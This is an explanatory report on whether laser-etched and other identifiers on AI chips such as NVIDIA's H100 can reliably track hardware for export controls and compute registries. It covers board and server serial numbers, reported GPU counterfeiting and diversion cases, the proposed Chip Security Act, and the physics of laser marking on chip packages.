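# Laser-etched identifiers on AI chips: how permanent and how forgeable are they as a way to track computing hardware?

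## What identifies an AI chip, and what would it mean to forge that identity?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. One well-known example is NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022. Manufacturers put codes on such chips, and on the circuit boards and servers that house them, so that they can trace a faulty part to its batch or check whether a returned part is still under warranty. A serial number identifies a single item, while a lot code identifies the batch it came from. Some codes are printed on labels. Others are laser marks, made without ink by using a laser to change or remove a little of the surface. EESemi's *Laser Marking*, a 2005 primer, presents the technique as the main alternative to ink on chip packages.

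Proposals for governing AI would give these codes a second use. Export controls require a seller to get permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Under compute reporting, AI developers or cloud companies tell a government how much computing power they use to train AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses both policies, along with an international registry of AI chips. Enforcing export controls or compute reporting may require telling apart chips of the same model. A customs officer who finds an H100 in the wrong country wants to know which sale it came from, and a regulator adding up declared hardware wants to be sure that two companies have not declared the same chip.

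*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of chip serial numbers, owners, declared uses and transfers. Each entry is only as reliable as the link between the serial number and the physical chip, and that link is weaker than the term "chip serial number" suggests.

### From die to rack

People use the word "chip" for several objects that sit one inside another. The innermost is the die, the rectangle of silicon that holds the transistors. A package encloses the die and connects it to the outside. The package is mounted on a circuit board or a small board called a module. Boards go into a server, and servers go into a metal frame called a rack. The layers have separate product names. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025), which concerns a successor to the H100, describes a die called GB102-A01 inside a package called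 GB100-886N-A1. The package came from an eight-processor product called the HGX B200, which came from a Supermicro server with its own model number.

The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured*. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) lists the company's name, the year 2024 and the design code T254G-A01 among the markings on the die of a smaller NVIDIA processor. Markings like these describe the design, so an inspector could not use them to distinguish between dies of the same design.

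Each H100 chip, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU), has its own identity in its circuits rather than on its surface. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper for NVIDIA, describes a Per Device Identifier embedded in every GPU chip and a secret cryptographic key that NVIDIA burns into tiny fuses in each H100. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys its own copies of the secret key during manufacture. A user's software can then check the chip's certificate to confirm that NVIDIA made the chip.

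One would expect to find a laser mark on the chip's package. A writer for the hardware site ServeTheHome handled an H100 at NVIDIA's headquarters in April 2022 and described a central die surrounded by six smaller blocks, five of them working memory and one for manufacturing yield and structural support. From a photograph taken on that visit, Tom's Hardware read revision A1, the code U8A603.L06, and a packaging date in the last week of 2021. None of these is a number for an individual chip. The code looks like a lot code, though Tom's Hardware does not identify it as one.

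The package may well still carry an individual code. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* mentions in passing that some of NVIDIA's gaming processors have a small square barcode separate from the text. NVIDIA's public guidance on serial numbers does not show whether the H100 has such a code. *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (NVIDIA, 2023) describes a printed sticker and several ways to read the number through software. It does not discuss marks on the package or die, including where they are, whether a laser makes them, or whether they differ between units.

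Much more public information is available at the board level. A Lenovo Press product guide lists two forms of NVIDIA's H100: a card that plugs into a slot, and a module, of the type called SXM, that sits with seven others on a large baseboard. According to NVIDIA, the card's serial number is on a sticker on the rear plate, near the metal bracket and beside a barcode. NVIDIA says every one of its GPUs has such a sticker in a visible place. But the SXM module has no bracket, so this description doesn't show where to find the number on the version that fills most large AI servers. In both forms, what NVIDIA calls the H100's serial number is on a label rather than laser-marked.

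An administrator can read the same number without opening the server, through a program called nvidia-smi or the server's management controller. NVIDIA's documentation for nvidia-smi describes the serial number as globally unique, immutable and identical to the number printed on the board. It also lists a UUID, which corresponds to no physical label, and a 64-bit number called the Per Device Identifier. NVIDIA warns that several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number, and recommends the UUID to users who want to address a particular GPU consistently. The serial number therefore identifies a board, which on many products holds one GPU.

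The next level above the board is the server. NVIDIA's own server for this chip, the DGX H100, holds eight GPUs. NVIDIA's introduction to the system shows a GPU tray and a motherboard tray inside a chassis that is 14 inches high and weighs up to 130 kilograms, but gives no location for a serial label on the chassis. The management interface that NVIDIA documents in its 2023 guide has separate serial-number fields for the baseboard, the chassis and each GPU, although the chassis field is blank in the sample output, which comes from an earlier generation of hardware.

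A rack holds network switches as well as servers, and the switches have their own identifying numbers. According to NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*, one such switch has its serial number, part number and network identifier on a small tab that pulls out of the rear panel. The rack itself is mostly a frame, and operators tend to identify it by its location.

### When the layers come apart

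These numbers are not interchangeable, because hardware gets taken apart, most commonly for repair. Dell publishes service instructions for replacing a single failed H100 in one of its servers. After the repair, the server has the same serial number but a different GPU. A licence or invoice that records only the server's number is therefore out of date about the chips inside after the first such replacement.

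NVIDIA's (2025) service manual for the DGX H100 lists other parts that customers can replace in their own data centres, including memory, drives, network cards and the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that stores cryptographic keys for the server. An electronic identifier is therefore tied to the machine only if the part that holds it cannot be removed.

A processor can also be removed from its board, and some factories in China do this routinely. In 2025, TechRadar described a plant that takes the processors and memory off GeForce RTX 5090 gaming cards and fits them to new boards shaped for server racks, with robots doing part of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, which relies on reporting by the *Financial Times*, says one earlier factory processed around 1,000 cards in November 2023 and about 4,000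 in December. Both articles are about gaming cards, and neither shows anyone moving an H100 package, which is bulkier and contains its own memory, to a new board.

According to heise online's *Almost perfect forgery*, cards stripped of their processor and memory are sometimes sold afterwards. Such a card presumably keeps its serial number sticker. If so, a genuine serial number stays on a board with no chip, while the chip is used elsewhere under a different number or none.

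Reading the serial number through software does not obviously solve this. NVIDIA does not explain in the nvidia-smi documentation whether the number is stored in the GPU or in a separate memory on the board, so it is unclear which number a processor would report after being moved to another board. The Per Device Identifier and the secret key are more clearly tied to the processor, because Nertney places both in the chip. Tracing the number on a crate to the silicon inside still requires a record that connects the layers, and somebody has to correct that record after every repair.

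### What "permanent" can mean

EESemi's primer lists permanence as one advantage of laser marks over ink marks. Permanence here means that the mark stays legible through the heat, handling and cleaning of a part's normal life. That is useful on a processor like the H100, which can draw 700 watts, but it doesn't cover deliberate attempts to remove or alter the mark.

Resistance to deliberate removal is a separate property, and it depends on who is trying, their tools and their budget. On the fake graphics cards that TechSpot reported on, forgers had erased the original text on the processors and engraved new text with a laser. The original text may have been durable enough for normal use in a gaming computer, but that did not stop the forgers from removing it. They left the small square codes alone, and a repair technician could tell from the position of the code on the first card that the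 processor came from an older series.

Neither kind of toughness shows whether the item is genuine. In the case heise online describes, someone had mounted a processor from NVIDIA's older RTX 3000 series on the board of an RTX 4090, a more expensive card, and marked the processor AD102-300-A1, the correct designation for a 4090 processor. heise online presumes that the forger had a laser marker. If so, the false marking could last as long as the maker's own. Laser etching is equally durable whether the text is true or false, so it is no evidence of a chip's origin.

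Proof of origin has to rest on something a forger cannot reproduce. A visible code is a poor candidate because it is meant to be read, so it can be copied. The secret key in the H100's fuses is better because a buyer or thief cannot read it off the surface. Even so, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists designing chip identifiers that are hard to spoof among the field's unsolved problems.

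### Removal, re-marking, copying and transfer

"Forging" a chip's identity can refer to four different acts:

- Removal takes a mark away and puts nothing in its place, as when a reseller grinds the code off a package and sells the chip blank.
- Re-marking replaces the original mark with a false one, as with the RTX 3000 processor that acquired the designation of a 4090.
- Copying puts a genuine item's number on a second item: a trader prints the serial number of an H100 that is running lawfully in Texas on a sticker for another H100.
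- Transfer moves a genuine label or marked part from one item to another, as when the sticker from a dead card ends up on a working one.

A mark's durability matters only for removal and re-marking. Someone can copy a number without touching the original, so the depth of the engraving makes no difference. The copied number is correct and may match a real registry entry, but two objects now have it, and someone holding only one of them can't tell that from the number. A transfer puts an authentic mark on the wrong object.

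A laser mark is much harder to transfer than a label. Someone can move a sticker, and the number on it, from one chip to another, but a laser mark is part of the surface, so transferring it means moving the whole marked part. Marking the package directly therefore has the advantage of tying the number to the package, though the package can still be moved to another board, server or country as easily as before.

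Both sets of fake graphics cards also differ from diversion, the case that matters most for export control, in which controlled goods move to a buyer or country without authorisation to have them. The card forgers falsified the model so that a buyer would take a cheap processor for an expensive one, but the hardware did not match the claimed model. In the heise online case, the capacitors on the package belonged to the older generation, and the card never produced an image. A diverted H100 is a genuine, working H100 with the right capacitors, so its holder only needs to hide which H100 it is.

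## Who wants AI chips to be individually tracked, and what would the proposals require?

Interest in tracking individual AI chips comes mainly from two groups. Researchers who study possible AI treaties want to know where the world's advanced chips are, so that governments could check whether others are keeping their promises. Members of the US Congress want to stop chips from reaching China in violation of export controls. Both purposes involve telling one H100 from another, but the two groups have written far more about databases and location checks than about the identifier on the chip itself.

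### Registries in the research literature

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether AI developers were following rules on large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. As Ansari (2026) describes the scheme in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, low-level software on each chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model, compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, and store the result or send it to a server that the inspecting side trusts. Inspectors would then analyse the logs from a sample of chips. Although the scheme concerns what chips do more than where they are, inspectors would need a list of chips to draw a fair sample, and a way to match entries on the list to physical chips.

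Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, writing in the same year about AI chip smuggling to China, recommended a chip registry to help enforce export controls. For that purpose, a regulator mostly needs to know who holds each chip, much more than what it computes.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues suggested that manufacturers add a physical unique identifier to each chip at production, but they treated the method as an open question. They would limit most such measures to high-end data-centre chips, because the supply chain for ordinary chips is much less concentrated and including them would place too large a burden on privacy and economic growth. Production is also a convenient time to assign an identifier because few facilities make advanced chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen made chips of the sub-14-nanometre generations as of 2023.

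Chips can be monitored without relying much on identifiers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes first finding out where the chips are, either from governments' own declarations backed by inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under watch. In the low-tech version, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. If the cameras never fail, a correct count may be enough. But a count alone would not reveal that someone had swapped a working chip for a dead one of the same model, while individual identifiers might.

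In Scher and Thiergart's high-tech version, each chip reports its own location and uses a secret key to prove that the report is genuine. The identifier is electronic, and the main danger is that someone extracts the key and fakes the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

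*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry that would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from chipmakers and factories. After manufacture, a separate chain-of-custody system would track which organisations hold the chips. The sales and custody records must be linked to the same physical chip, so the proposal needs a serial number that stays with the chip when its owner changes.

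Ansari adds that the same paper proposes putting the serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which earlier entries are very hard to alter. That would protect the database against later tampering, but it would not show whether the sticker on a particular board belongs there.

Ansari's version of a registry would follow each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari rates registry systems as "near-term", which the paper uses to mean that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The identifier is less mature than the database. One candidate Ansari mentions is the physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny random differences between chips, but its security and feasibility still need research. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, because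 making it impossible is unrealistic. An identifier could meet this standard even if it were removable, as long as removal left a trace an inspector could find.

None of these proposals specifies laser etching. A laser mark would fit Sastry and colleagues' description of a physical identifier added at production, but so would other marks. The electronic schemes would not need a visible mark, except perhaps to help an inspector find the right chip in a crowded server.

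### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most advanced attempt to turn tracking into law is the Chip Security Act, which eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill required companies such as NVIDIA to include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill has since become more flexible. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a detailed later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

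Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Secretary would first have to report to Congress on the options within 210 days and publish draft regulations within 270 days.

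The Act would cover advanced chips, and computers containing them, that already fall under certain export-control categories and are designed or marketed for data centres. It would therefore probably not cover the gaming cards that Chinese factories rebuild for server racks, at least when they leave the United States as gaming cards.

The bill's definition of a chip security mechanism takes in software, firmware, hardware and physical security measures. It includes:

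- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the destination approved for the end user;
- periodic attestations, in which a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable confirms that it can account for all the products;
- location checks in which a product answers signals, or "pings", from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism or combination that, in the Secretary's judgement, can show "with significant confidence" that the product has not gone to a forbidden destination.

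Only one of these is required, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and the Commerce Department chooses which. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. So a law that many people describe as a location-tracking mandate could in practice require only inventory checks.

Serial numbers would matter most in such a regime, because an auditor who finds the expected 800 GPUs in a building still has to establish that they are the ones the exporter shipped. Attestation raises a similar problem. As a condition of attestation, the bill requires the company to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of the products. Including repair is important because repairs put server-level records out of date.

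The wording of the main duty has also changed. The version that Rehman quotes, which a House committee approved in March 2026, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text replaces this with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the Secretary's report to Congress. Commerce would therefore have considerable influence over how strict its own obligation is.

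### A record of each product, but no named identifier

The Act would also let the Secretary create something close to a chip registry. The Secretary could verify the ownership and location of exported products and keep a record of each one's location and current end user. To compile that record, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the products. All of these steps are optional, since the Act uses the word "may".

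A record with an entry for each product needs some way to tell the products apart, but Huizenga's text does not specify serial numbers, labels, surface marks or any other method. It also leaves open the level of identification, since a covered product can be an integrated circuit or a whole computer. If Commerce recorded one entry per server, a single entry could cover eight GPUs, and the record would not show whether someone had later removed them.

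The record would also have a gap for products inside the United States, because the bill does not direct the Secretary to apply any of its requirements to them. If a company in Texas bought a GPU for its own data centre and later smuggled it abroad, the federal record might have no entry for it. An inspector who found the GPU overseas would learn that nobody had reported exporting it, which is good reason for suspicion, but would have to find out from the manufacturer who had bought it.

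### The clause about changes to hardware

One clause of the bill concerns physical changes to hardware, but it does not obviously cover laser marks. It states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to mandate a location verification mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware". A laser mark physically changes a chip, but it identifies the chip without showing where it is. The clause also limits what the Act commands, and it is not worded as a general ban on hardware requirements.

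The Act's text does not require marks, and a mark alone probably would not qualify as a chip security mechanism. It might count as a "physical security mechanism", but the Secretary would still need a way to verify whether the product had been diverted, and a number engraved on the package does not show where the chip is. A mark could support an audit or inventory that checks this.

If Commerce decided that inventories needed better marks, designers such as NVIDIA would be responsible for them. The bill does not direct the Secretary to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that only fabricate chips for others. NVIDIA would have to arrange the marking with its manufacturers, as it already arranges the rest of production.

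Two years after enactment, and then annually for three years, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms. Each assessment would have to examine how susceptible the methods are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale, which could include how durable an identifier is. These are better tests of a laser mark than whether it is "permanent", because a forger who can alter one package in a day of careful work is a much smaller problem than one who can alter a thousand.

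The final regulations may also require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a product has stayed where it should. This includes cases where there is evidence that someone tried to spoof or falsify the mechanism. If an inventory relied on serial number stickers, moving a sticker from one board to another would presumably count as such an attempt.

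### From the committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office. A week earlier, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency. Brian Mast, the chairman, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that the chips it exports do not end up with the Chinese military.

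Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga's amendment is dated 28 June 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the House's.

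The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's defence bill. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiators expected to release a final text in December.

The Act's prospects improved on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members want in the defence package. Scott's support probably extends to the Chip Security Act, but the article does not name the bills. As of 5 December 2026, the Act is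 a proposal that Congress may or may not include in the defence bill, and exporters have no duties under it.

### Do exporters already have to record serial numbers?

Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security for controlled sales. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, notes in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that licence applications carry no presumption of approval, so the bureau has a good deal of freedom to attach conditions.

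CBO does not mention serial numbers in its account of the current rules or in its list of what the bill would add. Its description of the licensing system therefore shows no general duty to record the serial number of every exported GPU, though individual licences or record-keeping rules might require it.

Companies very likely keep such records anyway. The Act would let the Commerce Department demand information from companies that help produce, sell or transfer AI chips but do not need a licence. CBO expects that this information "would be readily available" to them. That is plausible for serial numbers, which manufacturers use for warranties and repairs.

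But a company that keeps records for its own purposes can decide how long to keep them and whether they cover GPUs or only servers. It may also lose track of the hardware after the first sale. The Act's information power could make those private records usable by a regulator, if Commerce decides that the information it needs includes serial numbers.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, came out against the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, according to a Newsroom America article that draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course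 we can do this."

This is weaker evidence than a public statement would be, because Foster wants the bill to pass, he said the representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But his account has some independent support. In 2025 Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

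That reticence suggests that the two sides may really disagree about smuggled chips. It is evidently possible to locate chips for a customer who wants to know where they are, but it is harder when a smuggler disconnects them or tries to falsify their answers, and Foster's account does not show that NVIDIA has promised to do that. The objection also applies much more strongly to pings than to the rest of the Act. Auditing GPUs by serial number may be laborious and fallible, but it is not untested technology, since companies and inspectors have counted equipment for a long time.

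Cost is harder to judge because the available figures cover only part of it. CBO estimates that the Act would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly to pay the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also expects supplying the required information to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. Neither figure includes what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, which CBO leaves out because a condition for getting an export licence does not legally count as a mandate.

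Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers for software location checks would cost under $1 million over several years. That is very little compared with the price of the chips, but it does not cover audits. Nobody in this debate appears to have estimated the cost of a scheme for marking the surface of each chip individually, although a manufacturer that already marks its packages would presumably spend more on keeping the records than on the marking.

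Even researchers who favour governing AI through hardware worry about privacy. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks. A complete record of which companies hold which chips, and where, would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. Supporters of location checks can reply that the checks need not be very precise. Scher and Thiergart note that on-chip methods could reveal only a chip's general location, which is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China.

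The bill addresses some of these worries. It requires the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing enhanced mechanisms, and it does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or mechanisms that would seriously weaken a chip's security. A laser mark emits no signal and collects no data, so its privacy risk comes almost entirely from the database that records the marked chips.

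The last main objection is that tracking could push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which countries build separate supply chains to escape controls, as a risk of governing compute. CBO expects the government to deny more export licences because of the Act, so some lost sales are likely.

In response, Huizenga's text would require an annual assessment of foreign competitors and allow the Secretary to waive the requirements. To grant a waiver, the Secretary must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. As an incentive for industry, the Secretary may also recommend looser export controls for products that carry the mechanisms. A company that can show where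 its chips are might then be able to sell them in more countries.

Some critics think the Act demands too little. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that "periodic" inspections would give holders of smuggled chips time to move them, and that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the GPU could connect.

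## How does a laser write a code on a chip?

Chip makers have marked their products since the first semiconductor devices went on sale, and in the early decades they used ink. A machine pressed a stamp onto an ink pad and then onto each chip. *Laser marking techniques*, a 1990s patent by Corbett for the memory maker Micron, lists the drawbacks. The ink smudged if touched before it dried, and its quality varied with temperature, humidity and the condition of the stamp. To leave time for drying, a factory might have to stamp its chips before it knew which ones worked, so it marked some that it later threw away.

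Counterfeiting gave the industry another reason to switch from ink to lasers. According to Wheeler (1998), in *Chip Makers Weigh Benefits and Costs of Laser Marking Systems*, people came to doubt that ink was permanent enough as fake chips appeared, and laser companies were selling the first marking systems by the early 1980s. The article gives no cases or figures, so it is hard to tell how much counterfeiting mattered compared with smudges and drying time.

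CPU Shack's *Sushi Tacos and Lasers* (2019), by a collector and historian of processors, reports that in 1987 Intel became the first semiconductor manufacturer to use lasers on all types of component, including ceramic packages. It reports that the share of ceramic packages needing rework fell from 2 to 4% with ink to below 0.05% with lasers, and that productivity rose by a quarter. Intel's *PCN 116769-00, Product Marking, Changing the Tool used for Topside Mark* (2019) confirms that the company still marks finished processors with lasers.

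Laser marking had mixed success against counterfeiting. A laser needs no stencil or stamp, so an operator can cross out an old marking and write a new one just by changing the program. According to CPU Shack, this made re-marking much easier. In *AMD Warns About Counterfeit Chips*, an analyst recalls that people were still re-marking processors with higher speeds in the era of Intel's 486, a chip from 1989.

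### What the beam does to the surface

A laser marker focuses a beam onto a small spot and steers the spot along the shape of each character. The surface absorbs some of the light and heats up. The kind of mark depends on the material and how hot it gets.

A laser can mark many metals with heat alone. Close to its melting point, the surface reacts with oxygen in the air and darkens, which the marking trade calls annealing. *The different mechanisms by which a laser can mark a surface*, a short guide from the British research institute TWI, puts the affected depth at about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The coloured layer can be much thinner. *Influence of Laser Marking Parameters on Color Generation* (Lazov, Angelov and colleagues, 2026) describes oxide films on metal that are only 0.02 to 0.35 micrometres thick. Their colour comes from interference between light reflected at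 the top and bottom of the film, so a slightly thicker film has a different colour.

If the spot gets hotter, the metal melts and hardens again with a rougher surface, which scatters light differently from the smooth metal around it. Lazov, Teirumnieks and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Technological Parameters on the Contrast of Copper Surfaces*, measured how visible such marks are. They defined contrast as the fraction of the unmarked surface's reflectance that was lost in marking, so a mark with 0% contrast would be invisible and one with 100% would be perfectly black. A slow-moving beam melted and boiled the copper, giving a contrast of 67%. When the beam moved seven times as fast, the surface was half as rough and the contrast fell to about 24%.

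At still higher intensities, the beam vaporises material and leaves a groove, which is what people usually mean by engraving. According to TWI, the groove can be up to about 100 micrometres deep. Some of the ejected material hardens again along its sides.

A laser can also change the colour of a plastic, either because pigments in it react to the light or because the plastic expands where the beam hits it and reflects light differently. *Review and Assessment of Existing and Future Techniques for Traceability*, which concentrates on ABS, a common plastic, also lists charring and foaming as possible effects. On a painted, inked or anodised part, the beam can remove the top layer to expose a different colour underneath.

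"Laser-etched" can therefore describe marks of very different depths. An oxide film on steel may be a hundred times thinner than an engraved groove, so the two may not wear equally well.

### How wavelength and pulse length matter

Most lasers that mark chips emit near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Doubling the light's frequency inside the laser halves its wavelength and turns it green, and tripling the frequency makes it ultraviolet. Tönnies and Müller, in *Laser marking meets diverse challenges in fab and packaging*, give two reasons to use these shorter wavelengths. A lens can focus them to a smaller spot, so the characters can be finer. Many materials also absorb green or ultraviolet light more strongly, so the energy stays near the surface and does less damage underneath. But green and ultraviolet lasers cost more, and they mark more slowly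 because they are less powerful.

Tönnies and Müller work for Coherent, a company that sells such lasers, but the physics is not in dispute. Carbon dioxide lasers are common on circuit boards but rare on chips. They have the longest wavelength of any marking laser, so their spot is too large for tiny characters and their heat spreads too far.

Marking lasers usually work in very short pulses, which end before much of the heat can spread. Summarizing earlier research, Lazov and colleagues report that longer pulses generally carry more energy and mark more deeply, while shorter pulses produce finer features with less heat damage around them.

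In their copper experiment, the highest contrast was 67% in one series and 79% in another whose pulses were twice as long. The longer pulses also carried twice the energy, so the comparison does not show that the shorter pulses caused the lower contrast.

A mark's depth also doesn't determine its contrast. A very shallow mark can be easy to see if the colour changes enough, while a deep groove in black plastic can be hard to see if it stays black. Corbett complained that oil on the surface could hide a simple burned mark, and that the mark was visible only at certain angles to the light, whereas ink showed up from nearly any direction.

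### Four surfaces

Ordinary chip packages are mostly black epoxy moulded around the die. Near-infrared light turns the surface of the epoxy into a grey or white powder that stands out well against the black. Tönnies and Müller give a depth of 30 to 50 micrometres for packages thick enough to tolerate it, and Coherent (2024) repeats the figure. Chip makers seem a little more cautious. On its support forum, Infineon gives 30 micrometres as the maximum for one of its memory chips, and CPU Shack gives about 25 for packages. These last two depths are roughly a quarter to a third of the thickness of a sheet of office paper. Where the epoxy over the die is very thin, the mark can be at most 10 micrometres deep, and manufacturers increasingly use green light.

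Bare silicon is partly transparent to near-infrared light. This helps a laser cut a deep identification number near the edge of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts the dies, where the silicon isn't used for computing. On the die itself, light that passes through the silicon could damage the circuits, so factories prefer green light there. These marks are only a few microns deep, according to CPU Shack.

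A factory marks the silicon itself when no plastic covers it. In a flip chip, the die sits with its circuits facing the board and its blank back facing up. Laser Focus World's *Advanced wafer marking* (2002) explains that manufacturers then have to put the chip type and lot number on the back, usually before they cut up the wafer. ServeTheHome could see the central die of the H100 it handled, which suggests that the package has no lid over the silicon. A mark on an AI chip could therefore plausibly be on the bare silicon, though it could also be on the frame around the die.

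Other processors have a metal lid that spreads heat, and manufacturers commonly mark it with near-infrared lasers. Copper reflects much of this light, so the beam must be more intense to affect it. But lids are often copper thinly plated with nickel, so results on bare copper may not carry over exactly. An advantage of marking the lid is that it keeps the laser away from the die.

Circuit boards, and the small boards inside chip packages, have a thin green coating called solder resist that protects the copper wiring. The laser has to change the coating's colour without exposing the copper or making the coating peel. Green lasers are standard for this, according to Tönnies and Müller, and some manufacturers use ultraviolet on high-end boards.

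### Why a working chip needs a shallow mark

A chip can't be engraved as deeply as a part with a steel casing, because its circuits lie a fraction of a millimetre below the surface. Coherent's *SmartProtect* (2020) describes high-capacity memory chips with several dies stacked under less than 100 micrometres of epoxy. An engraving at the maximum depth TWI gives would go through the epoxy.

The beam can do damage well below the bottom of the mark. *Localized Die Metallization Damage Induced during Laser-marking of a Semiconductor Package* (Paranal, 2007), by an engineer at Intel's factory in the Philippines, describes a case found during tests of a new package. The epoxy in chip packages contains tiny spheres of transparent silica, which passed the marking beam down to the die, where it damaged the metal wiring.

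A year later, *An analytical technique to assess the risk of laser damage* (Patterson, 2008) described a way to look for such paths without destroying the chip. Patterson scanned a weaker infrared laser, which does not burn epoxy, across the top of a finished package and measured the current in the chip's power connections. Light that reaches silicon releases electric charge, so a current appeared wherever the beam got through the package. One chip that had passed all its electrical tests had at least eleven such places. This was a single sample, and none of the eleven had caused a failure, but a stronger marking beam could have followed the same paths.

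Bare silicon is also brittle, and a groove concentrates stress. Schmadlak, Yeung and colleagues (2015) warn that manufacturers need to control laser marking carefully to avoid weakening the die. Some of the same engineers deliberately broke marked dies in *Flip chip laser mark bare die strength characterization* (Muniandy, Schmadlak and colleagues, 2016). Different mark profiles had different depths, and depth correlated with the force needed to break the die. An unmarked die always cracks from its edge, where cutting the wafer leaves small defects, so the goal was to keep the marked area no weaker than the edge.

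Muniandy and colleagues also mention that for most products, an inspector passes or rejects the mark by eye and nobody measures its depth. If that is still common, someone checking the depth of a suspicious mark would often have no record of how deep the genuine one should be.

These limits matter for tracking because the obvious way to make a mark harder to remove is to cut it deeper, and chip makers have very little room to do that. Adding a second mark later is also risky. Infineon warns customers that extra laser marking may damage the product and will void the warranty. If a regulator wanted a government number on every AI chip, it would be better for the manufacturer to include it in the original mark than for importers to add it.

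### What the code contains

Corbett says a mark usually contains the company name, a part or serial number, and other information such as the lot number or the die's location on the wafer. Many marks also have a date code, like the one on the H100 that Tom's Hardware examined. Even several lines of text can't distinguish a package from others in its batch unless they include a serial number, or a lot code combined with a position that no other chip in the lot has.

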